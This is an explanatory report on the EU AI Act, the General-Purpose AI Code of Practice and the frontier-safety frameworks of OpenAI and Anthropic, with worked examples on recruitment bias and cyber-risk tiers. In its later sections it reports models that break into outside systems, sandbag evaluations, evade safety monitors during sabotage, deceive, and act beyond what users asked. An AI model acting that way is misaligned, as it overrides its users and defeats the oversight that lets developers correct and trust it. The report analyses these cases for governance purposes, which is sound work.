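The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started to apply. It postponed the rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products under Annex I from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The legislators cited late standards and guidance, as well as member states' delays in setting up supervisory authorities.

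Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) presents the extra time as a chance for the standards committee to publish its work. But the new dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply in December 2027 even if the committee hasn't finished. The Commission can write its own common specifications if the standards aren't published, but someone would still have to settle the same technical questions.

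If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment company could launch its program in November 2027 and avoid the assessment for years. Software companies update their products often, though, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates regulators treat as significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design stays the same.

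### Discrimination in the applicant-ranking program

Suppose the provider trained its program on ten years of applications and a record of whom recruiters invited to interview. If the recruiters favoured men, the program can learn the same preference even if the provider removes each applicant's sex from the data, because hobbies, career breaks and school names may provide much the same information.

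For this hazard, the Act's requirements fit into the same parts as the kettle's entry for electric shock.

| Part of the entry | Applicant-ranking program |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Intended use in recruitment or selection |
| Hazard | Discrimination; the provider works out which groups the program could disadvantage, and how |
| Safeguards | Finding and correcting bias in the data; a recruiter who can override the ranking; clear instructions |
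| Required evidence | The origin and characteristics of the data; methods for detecting bias; signed and dated test reports; metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts; accuracy for particular groups; the risk management record |
| Pass mark | No figure in the Act; thresholds that suit the intended purpose |
| Who decides that the evidence is enough | The provider, before sale |
| Consequence of failing | No valid declaration or CE marking, and therefore no lawful sale |

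The required evidence is fairly specific. A provider that had never tested its program for discrimination could not honestly complete the file. The harder task for a provider is deciding whether its test results are good enough.

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a panel of experienced recruiters has independently decided which of them are qualified for the job.

| | Men | Women |
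|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 300 | 200 |
| Shortlisted by the program | 200 | 160 |
| Shortlisted and qualified | 180 | 120 |

The program shortlists 20 percent of the men and 16 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.8. This is right at the limit of a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, under which a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Among qualified applicants the difference disappears, because the program shortlists 60 percent of both men and women. Yet 90 percent of the shortlisted men are qualified, compared with 75 percent of the shortlisted women, which suggests that the program is more lenient towards women.

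Building a better program would not solve the provider's problem. A program that never made a mistake would shortlist all 300 qualified men and all 200 qualified women, and the ratio of selection rates would be 0.67, well below four-fifths. Selection rates are still worth measuring because the panel may have underrated the women, in which case a program that agreed with it perfectly would repeat its bias.

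The Act does not specify which of these measures the provider should use or how large a difference is acceptable. EU equality law has no fixed ratio either. It prohibits apparently neutral practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are objectively justified. A court can apply that test to one employer after hearing both sides, but the provider has to apply it in advance for every employer that might buy the program.

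The Act also sets no minimum number of people from each group in the test, whereas the FDA's order on imaging software ties the number to a confidence interval. A provider of recruitment software could test its program on 12 disabled applicants and report its accuracy for that group without clearly missing any figure in the Act. If there were an outside assessor, they could still object that the data were not "sufficiently representative".

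Better testing for bias may require sensitive data. CVs seldom state an applicant's ethnicity or religion, and data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The 2026 amendments put the permission to use it for finding and correcting bias in a new Article 4a. A provider may use it only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The provider must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias, if not before. Providers that test for bias with such data therefore have to do a fair amount of legal work first.

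### Self-assessment and its critics

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that none of the major frameworks for AI, including the EU's, defines acceptable risk in numbers or provides a technical way to check it. They also cite legal scholar Martin Ebers's criticism that providers largely certify their own compliance. These problems make each other worse, because the provider of a recruitment system has neither an outside assessor who could make up for a vague criterion nor a precise criterion that would limit how leniently it can assess itself.

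Levy and Perl want a public authority to set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test would then calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate without access to its internal workings. They base this on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation.

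Separating the two decisions makes sense, since how much risk the public should bear is not just an engineering question. But the proposed test is poorly suited to detecting discrimination. It makes small random changes to an input and estimates how likely they are to cause a wrong answer. A program that consistently marked women down could do very well on this test, because its answers would hardly change. Numbers can also be falsely reassuring when the evidence behind them is weak, as with Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery.

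The Act's open wording has a reasonable defence. Schnitzer and colleagues note that EU product legislation generally leaves technical specifications to standards, because the state of the art changes too quickly to write into law. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's treatment of risk with proportionality, the principle that a legal burden should be in proportion to its aim. The right test also depends on the setting. A warehouse hiring 200 packers has enough applicants for a meaningful comparison of selection rates, but a hospital choosing one surgeon from nine applicants does not. If the Act had required a single ratio, the error-free program in the example above would have failed the test.

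This is a convincing argument against one fixed test, but it does not justify letting the provider decide alone. When a rule leaves more to judgement, it matters more who makes that judgement, and here it is the company that wants to sell the product. Authorities can inspect the file later, but by then employers may have used the program to reject thousands of people. Employers must tell applicants that they are using such a program, but a rejected applicant cannot see how it ranked everyone else and so has little chance of noticing a bias.

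The Commission could change this without a new act of Parliament. Article 43(6) empowers it to extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to other Annex III areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. There can be almost no evidence on the first point before 2028. In the meantime, the standard on bias could require every provider to report the same few measures, for the same groups, with confidence intervals. Even without thresholds, this would let employers compare products and make it harder for a company to report one flattering measure and hide the others.

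### The model inside the program

The conformity assessment applies to a system with an intended use, such as a recruitment program, but not to a general-purpose model as such. Many companies will build their recruitment programs on another developer's model, so the program's provider has to document a component it did not make. Under the 2026 text of Article 25, the provider must agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply.

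An employer can also become a provider unintentionally. If it sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it may change the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one and take on the provider's duties under Article 25. It would then need technical documentation covering training data it has never seen. The chatbot's original provider normally has to help, unless that provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

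The Act covers general-purpose models separately, in Chapter V. Its duties fall on the model's developer, whether or not the model has an Annex III use. Developers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to those models' capabilities.

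## How hazards get onto the list for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models four duties. They must evaluate their models with up-to-date, standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect their models and the computers they run on against attack.

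The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 names the hazards, which these duties do not. Its longest chapter, on safety and security, sets out a procedure for complying with Article 55. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission over nine months, with comments from companies, civil society and governments.

Whether Article 55 applies to a model depends largely on how much computation was used to train it. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough to be covered if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. This number is a rough proxy for capability and an even rougher one for danger. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the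 threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

### What signing the code does

The code is a voluntary way to meet binding duties. Under Article 55(2), a developer may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reported that the Commission found the code adequate on August 1, 2025.

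Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. Article 55 reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, although CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as the benefit of signing. The code's stated objectives, reproduced on an unofficial site (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), include the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The regulator could therefore still find a company non-compliant even if it carried out every measure.

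Signing the code makes it easier to deal with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Other developers must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that don't sign it. Meta announced that it would not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

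The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, but because the code is voluntary, the Office can only invite signatories to sign an updated version, and they may withdraw at any time. Unlike a device maker facing new special controls, a company that objected to a hazard added to the list could decline to sign the update and try to satisfy Article 55 in some other way.

### Two ways onto the list

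What the code calls a systemic risk is, at this stage, mostly a hazard in the engineering sense, because a company has to list it before estimating how likely it is. Measure 2.1 puts four of them on every signatory's list:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm.** A model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
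- **Cyber offence.** A model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the drafters chose candidate risks by looking for harms that spread quickly, set off other harms or are hard to reverse. They also applied practical criteria: major international reports should already recognise the risk, methods for assessing it should exist or be within reach, and earlier work should have shown that at least part of it can be assessed.

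These practical criteria make sense for a list that companies have to act on within months. They also favour hazards that researchers already study, so a danger that nobody knows how to test for is less likely to be listed, however serious it might be.

That draft had a fifth entry, large-scale illegal discrimination. One of the drafters' concerns was that a biased model could pass its bias on to many products built on it, such as recruitment programs. In the final code, discrimination is only an example of a risk that a company might identify for itself. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had criticised the third draft for narrowing the range of risks.

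The best legal argument for the change is that discrimination isn't specific to the most advanced models, since much weaker programs can discriminate too. But the drafters of the second version worked from the same legal definition of systemic risk and still included discrimination. A practical argument against the change is that one test by the model's developer could catch a bias that dozens of recruitment companies would otherwise have to find separately.

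Measure 2.1 also requires the company to look for risks beyond the four specified ones. The company must compile a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, privacy violations, concentration of power and harm to animals. The company must consider what it knows about its own and similar models, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office.

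Next, the company examines where each risk might come from, using three lists in Appendix 1. The first has 14 capabilities, such as long-range planning and tool use. The second has 10 propensities, meaning things a model tends to do whether or not anyone wants it to, such as making up facts or resisting changes to its goals. The third has 13 circumstances, including the number of users, the amount of human oversight and how easily someone can remove the model's safeguards.

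A risk stays on the list only if it is specific to advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that use the model. One example is chatbots reinforcing the harmful beliefs of psychologically vulnerable people. This hazard fits under public health, and the code explicitly mentions mental health. The model's persuasive ability and its tendency to mislead are plausible sources of the hazard, and a popular chatbot reaches many people.

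It is much less clear whether the hazard is specific to advanced capabilities. A company could argue that an older, weaker chatbot does the same thing, so this isn't a systemic risk. Someone else could reply that a better model holds longer and more convincing conversations, which makes the harm worse. The code lets the company decide first, though the company must describe its search to the AI Office, which can then object. Even so, this filter makes the search less open than it first appears.

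### Cyber offence from scenario to decision

Once a hazard is on the list, the company has to work out how it could lead to harm and decide whether the danger is acceptable. Cyber offence is a convenient example because the attacks are fairly easy to picture.

The company begins with one or more scenarios, such as a small criminal group with little expertise using the model to break into hospital networks and lock the staff out of patient records. The company gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as incident reports, interviews with security experts and what competing models can already do. It then tests the model. It might set the model hacking exercises, hire specialists to attack a practice network with the model's help, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Testers must also explore without a fixed script,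 in case the model can do something that nobody thought to test.

Risk modelling connects these results to the harm. The company traces the steps from when a criminal first asks the model for help to when a hospital loses its records, and considers where the model would make a difference. Then it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 groups a year attempt such an attack, one in 200 succeeds, and each success causes €30 million in damage. If the model raises the success rate to one in 50, expected successes rise from one a year to four, and expected annual damage rises from €30 million to €120 million. If the model also doubles the number of groups that try, expected annual damage rises to €240 million.

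Testing the model may help estimate the success rate, but it provides very little evidence about how many criminals will try. That number has to come from crime data or expert judgement, and a reader could reasonably doubt either. Perhaps for this reason, the code does not require a numerical estimate. A company can comply by describing a risk as "moderate", as long as its method is state of the art.

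The estimate alone does not settle whether the risk is acceptable. For that, the company needs tiers, which it must define by what a model can do and in a way that someone can measure. For cyber offence, it might use the following:

1. The model helps skilled attackers to work faster.
2. The model enables unskilled groups to exploit known flaws in poorly maintained systems.
3. The model finds new flaws in well-defended systems and exploits them without human help.

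The company must define at least one tier that its current model has not reached, so that it has a plan before a later model reaches it. It must also describe in general terms the safeguards each tier would require. It may use other criteria for a risk found in the open search if tiers are unsuitable, but it must use tiers for the four specified risks.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin. A model that tests slightly below the third tier might still belong there in practice, because the testers may not have brought out its full ability or criminals may find a way around its filters. The company must also judge the model's overall systemic risk. If either is unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

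Nobody outside the company has to approve this decision before release. By the time the model goes on sale, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report with its reasoning, its test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim report at once.

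CSET notes that companies set the level of acceptable risk themselves, but sees some protection in the requirement that they do so in advance. This stops a company from casually changing its tolerance when a release is at stake. The protection is fairly weak, because a company does not have to finalise the framework containing its tiers until two weeks before the model goes on sale, when it may already know many of the test results. It can also revise the framework later if it records the change and the reason. The AI Office would see a suspicious revision, but would have to be willing to challenge it.

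### One standard of evidence for every hazard

Appendix 3 has the most detailed rules on testing, and they apply equally to all the risks. Evaluations must have internal validity, meaning the result is accurate for the test as the testers ran it, and external validity, meaning the result is a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. Other researchers must also be able to reproduce the evaluations.

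Several requirements address known causes of falsely low results. Testers must bring out a model's full ability (elicitation) at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse the model. They must also give it the tools its users are likely to give it. Where a company relies on safeguards, testers must attack them. Similar rules would have helped with Boeing's battery.

Appendix 3 also lists suitable qualifications for testers, such as a doctorate or three years' work in a relevant field, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, unless the company searched properly and could not find any, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

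All of this would improve almost any test, but unlike the FDA's order on pain monitors, the code does not match any hazard, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, to its own test. Its example methods, which include question sets, benchmarks and uplift studies, apply to every risk. One company could assess cyber offence mainly with hacking exercises and another mainly with an uplift study. Both might comply, but their results would be hard to compare.

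Naming specific tests in a code is risky because developers can train a model on a well-known benchmark, deliberately or by accident, and new models may soon get nearly everything right. The score is then of little use. The second draft already excluded such saturated benchmarks from the state of the art. A code that named the best cyber test of 2025 could have required companies to keep running it in 2026, even if it had become nearly useless.

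The AI Office could publish a separate list of recommended tests for each hazard and revise it every few months. The argument against naming a test permanently in the code, which experts review every two years, would not apply to such a list. The code already obliges companies to consider relevant information from the Office and lets the Office issue guidance. Without a list, much depends on the term "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Experts will often disagree about where that forefront is, especially for a hazard such as loss of control, which has a much shorter history of testing than software security.

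### Why the code has no performance indicators

The drafters considered numerical targets. Their second draft included sample key performance indicators, each attached to a measure. These would have required at least 80 percent of the evaluations for the highest risk tier to be state of the art, and half of them to have been reproduced by independent teams or others. Companies would also have had to devote 75 percent as many engineering hours to elicitation for those evaluations as to their largest internal project unrelated to safety.

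The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains no indicators, although its drafters had expected to add more detail. According to its opening statement, the drafters "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead, and readers should not expect indicators in the final version. The statement gives little explanation for this decision.

The rest of the statement suggests that the drafters did this to simplify the code, keep it adaptable as technology changed, and avoid unnecessary proxy measures that companies could game. Companies had also complained that the proposed measures and indicators were too prescriptive and would lock in practices that were still changing quickly.

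The concern about gaming was justified. A company with seven state-of-the-art evaluations out of ten could raise its score from 70 to 88 percent by dropping two of the older ones, even if those two had occasionally caught something useful. A target for engineering hours would reward slow work as much as careful work.

The indicators did not set an acceptable result for any particular hazard either. Nearly all of them measured how a company carried out its assessment, so a company could have met every target and still found that its model was extremely dangerous.

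The final code also dropped a more important idea from the second draft's drafting principles, which suggested that a model with capability X might require safeguards Y, which the AI Office could track with indicators Z. If the drafters had specified X, Y and Z for each hazard, the result would have looked much like special controls. Under the final code, each company instead writes its own version in its framework. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework based largely on the code, with placeholder sections for a developer to complete.

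Some members of the European Parliament complained that the final text had weakened the provisions on assessing and reducing risk, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. CSET still judged the chapter considerably more demanding than companies' practices at the time. Both assessments can be right, because those practices were weak. In a review CSET cites, fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

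### Specific rules for security, examples for safety

Appendix 4 of the code does match problems to particular solutions. It covers theft or leaks of a model's weights, also called its parameters, and sabotage by insiders or by the model itself. It pairs each objective with at least one measure. Four of the about two dozen pairs follow.

| Security objective | Measure paired with it |
|---|---|
| Prevent people from copying the weights to unmanaged devices | Access controls on every device that stores them, with alerts |
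| Keep the weights unreadable in storage and transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, as appropriate |
| Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Isolated environments, known as sandboxes, around the model |
| Prevent insiders from using their jobs to get at the weights | Background checks on staff who may have access |

A company may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. The code requires every company to defend against insiders and against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

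Measure 5.1, on safety, is much looser. It requires companies to implement "appropriate" safeguards that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Its examples include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. The examples aren't tied to particular hazards, and a company could use none of them if it had something better.

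The drafters explained the difference in the second draft. They preferred to specify the outcome for AI risk reduction because the technical field was still developing, few solutions were known to work, and a fixed set of safeguards might become outdated or even counterproductive. Security engineers, by contrast, have protected valuable files for decades, and the draft could refer to several existing standards.

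This is a sensible distinction, but it gives the most specific rules to model theft, a hazard that comes before the main harms. Preventing theft does not stop a paying customer from using the model to plan an attack. The rules for some other risks could also be more specific. The code could require any company that offers a model with advanced biological capabilities through its own servers to monitor requests for signs of weapons work, while still allowing an equally good alternative. Such a rule would be much harder to write for loss of control.

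### Where the code and the companies disagree

OpenAI and Anthropic had their own lists of dangerous capabilities before the code existed. OpenAI's list is in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents tie hazards to safeguards through capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection.

| Hazard | EU code (2025) | OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Anthropic's policy (version 3.0, 2026) |
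|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Specified | Tracked, with thresholds | Listed, with thresholds |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Specified | Research category, without thresholds | Removed |
| Cyberattacks | Specified | Tracked, with thresholds | No threshold of its own |
| Loss of control | Specified | AI self-improvement tracked; related abilities, such as evading safeguards, are research categories | Covered through sabotage and automated research |
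| Harmful manipulation | Specified | Handled outside the framework | Not listed |
| Discrimination | Example in the open search | Not listed | Not listed |

The three lists agree most clearly on chemical and biological weapons. Loss of control is also on all three in some form. The code describes a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop a model, while the companies mostly list abilities that might lead to it, because they can test whether a model can do AI research but can't stage a real loss of control.

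The sharpest disagreement is over manipulation. OpenAI included persuasion as a category in its original 2023 framework and rated GPT-4o medium risk for it in 2024, but dropped the category in the 2025 version. The company now addresses persuasion through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The change follows from OpenAI's criteria for a tracked hazard. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A campaign that slowly distorts public opinion does not fit the last condition well. In the code, speed and irreversibility count in favour of including a risk but are not required, so it can include gradual harms more easily.

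It is also unclear whether manipulation should be treated as a hazard of the model or of its use. An experiment can show that a model changes people's minds in a ten-minute conversation, but the damage to an election would depend on who ran the campaign, how many voters it reached and what else they heard. OpenAI's usage rules address those factors more directly than a capability test would. However, usage rules work only while a company can see what its customers are doing. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, so at least one leading developer thinks a threshold can be set.

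Anthropic's policy formerly covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but the 2026 version keeps only chemical and biological ones. There is a reasonable case for treating nuclear weapons differently. Building one requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely, so good advice removes less of the difficulty. Much of the relevant knowledge is also secret, so a company can't easily test for it without government help. The code allows for this by including substitute tests for classified material among its examples.

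The case is weaker for radiological weapons. A device that spreads radioactive material needs no nuclear explosion, and hospitals and industry use suitable radioactive sources. Such a device would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic. That may be a good reason to give it less attention, but it is a judgement about severity and could change with new evidence.

For models on the EU market, neither company can settle these questions through its own policy alone. As signatories to the code, OpenAI must set measurable tiers for manipulation, and Anthropic must do the same for cyberattacks and CBRN risks, including radiological and nuclear ones. They can put these tiers in a separate framework for the AI Office. The public may see little of that framework, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

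## How company frameworks tie capability thresholds to safeguards

The EU's code calls for companies to define capability tiers and choose safeguards for each. Some companies were already doing this voluntarily. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

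The frameworks follow roughly the same steps. A company works out how a model could contribute to a disaster (a threat model) and describes the ability that would make this possible (a capability threshold). It tests whether a model has that ability. If the model does, the company adds safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and decides whether to go ahead.

This is close to the kettle's entry in the table of hazards, except in what triggers the requirements. A kettle's requirements are known before it reaches the laboratory, because they depend only on its being a kettle. In these frameworks, the tests also determine which requirements apply, because nobody knows whether a new model can help someone make a nerve agent until testers have tried it.

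### OpenAI's framework, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Among its five criteria for tracking a risk, "measurable" means a test can closely track the potential for harm, and "new" means nobody could have caused the same harm, on the same scale or at the same cost, with the tools available around 2021.

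OpenAI sets no threshold for dangers it cannot yet measure, but it puts some of them in a separate category for research. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use, for example by hiding an ability.

Three areas meet all the criteria, and each has two thresholds.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human intervention |
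| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

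OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, which is one that makes an existing danger significantly worse. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development as well, because a model can do harm inside the company or after it is stolen. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for Critical models, and its guideline for all three Critical thresholds was to halt further development until it had.

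Some thresholds compare models with a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research against what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, it could release ten models, each slightly more helpful than the last, without any of them crossing a threshold.

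Testing starts with automated evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The tests for biological weapons cover the process from the first idea to the release of the agent, including fixing problems in the laboratory. OpenAI can follow up with slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or assessments by outside experts. It treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

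The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders appointed by OpenAI's top management. The group considers all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, before deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. Unlike a leakage current of 0.8 milliamperes in a kettle, a score above the indicative threshold is therefore not decisive.

If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI lists the ways the harm could occur and chooses safeguards against each. It also decides how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and sets the level it must reach. For a malicious user, OpenAI might argue that the model will refuse to help despite clever attempts to trick it, that monitoring will catch the person in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, OpenAI might argue that the model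 reliably follows instructions or lacks the access it would need. OpenAI then collects the evidence and estimates the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report.

The weakest part of the framework is the standard for this evidence. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't define what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, praised the clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI chooses that level for each safeguard only once it has a particular release in mind.

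The Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The chief executive can also decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### The first model at the Critical level

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests.

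The timing makes it harder to tell how much the threshold itself affected OpenAI's actions. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It would probably have done much of this without any framework.

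In response to the finding about Astra, OpenAI also paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended automated monitoring to every use of the model with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant amount of this work was still on hold on August 18. The company estimated that its monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models.

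OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company concluded on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 percent on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

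Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control. These examples are alarming, but they cover far fewer systems than the "many" in OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI seems to have chosen caution given the remaining doubt.

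In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first.

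These are large improvements, including 91.5 percent compared with 59 percent, but OpenAI did not state in the announcement what refusal rate it had required. Readers therefore cannot tell whether 91.5 percent met the requirement, or by what margin. The rate also covers only the model's own refusals, not the filters and monitoring OpenAI added.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards for the release, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, disclosed that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found this mostly when it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra generally respected restrictions better than Sol did.

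The threshold seems to have led to real delay, more security and earlier public disclosure. But the 2025 framework had a stricter guideline, which called for halting development until OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level. OpenAI continued the parts of Astra's development that met its new controls, and it could argue that it had specified those controls as soon as they were needed. Because OpenAI wrote the guideline and judged its own compliance, it didn't need anyone outside the company to accept that argument.

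OpenAI had also expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. In mid-August 2026 it was still planning the revision, and in September it applied the 2025 definition to Astra. Earlier that year it had published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how its practices meet Californian and EU requirements. That document also covers manipulation and loss of control, but the Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks.

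### A release that OpenAI cancelled

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

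This is the clearest known case of a company giving up a planned release after safety tests. OpenAI stopped the release because of how the model behaved, not because it had reached a new level of ability. Under the framework, one way to argue that a very capable model is safe is to show that it gives minimal signs of deception and consistently follows instructions. Both claims would have been hard to defend for GPT-6.1 Astra. A framework that covered only dangerous abilities might have missed the problem, because the improved model could have had the same rating as the one OpenAI had just released.

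The same day, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company describes full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### Anthropic's fixed safety levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy looked more like a conventional safety rule. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which paired levels of capability with specific protections, and committed Anthropic to pausing development if a model was about to reach the next level and the protections weren't ready.

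The policy also set numerical requirements for testing, including a buffer so that a model that passed would still be below the dangerous level if Anthropic scaled up training sixfold. Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that, after a year, it found it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. It had also completed one round of tests three days late and left some basic elicitation techniques out of others.

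Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them beforehand. A company could still choose its tests and passing scores a few weeks before it evaluates each model.

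Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model could do this.

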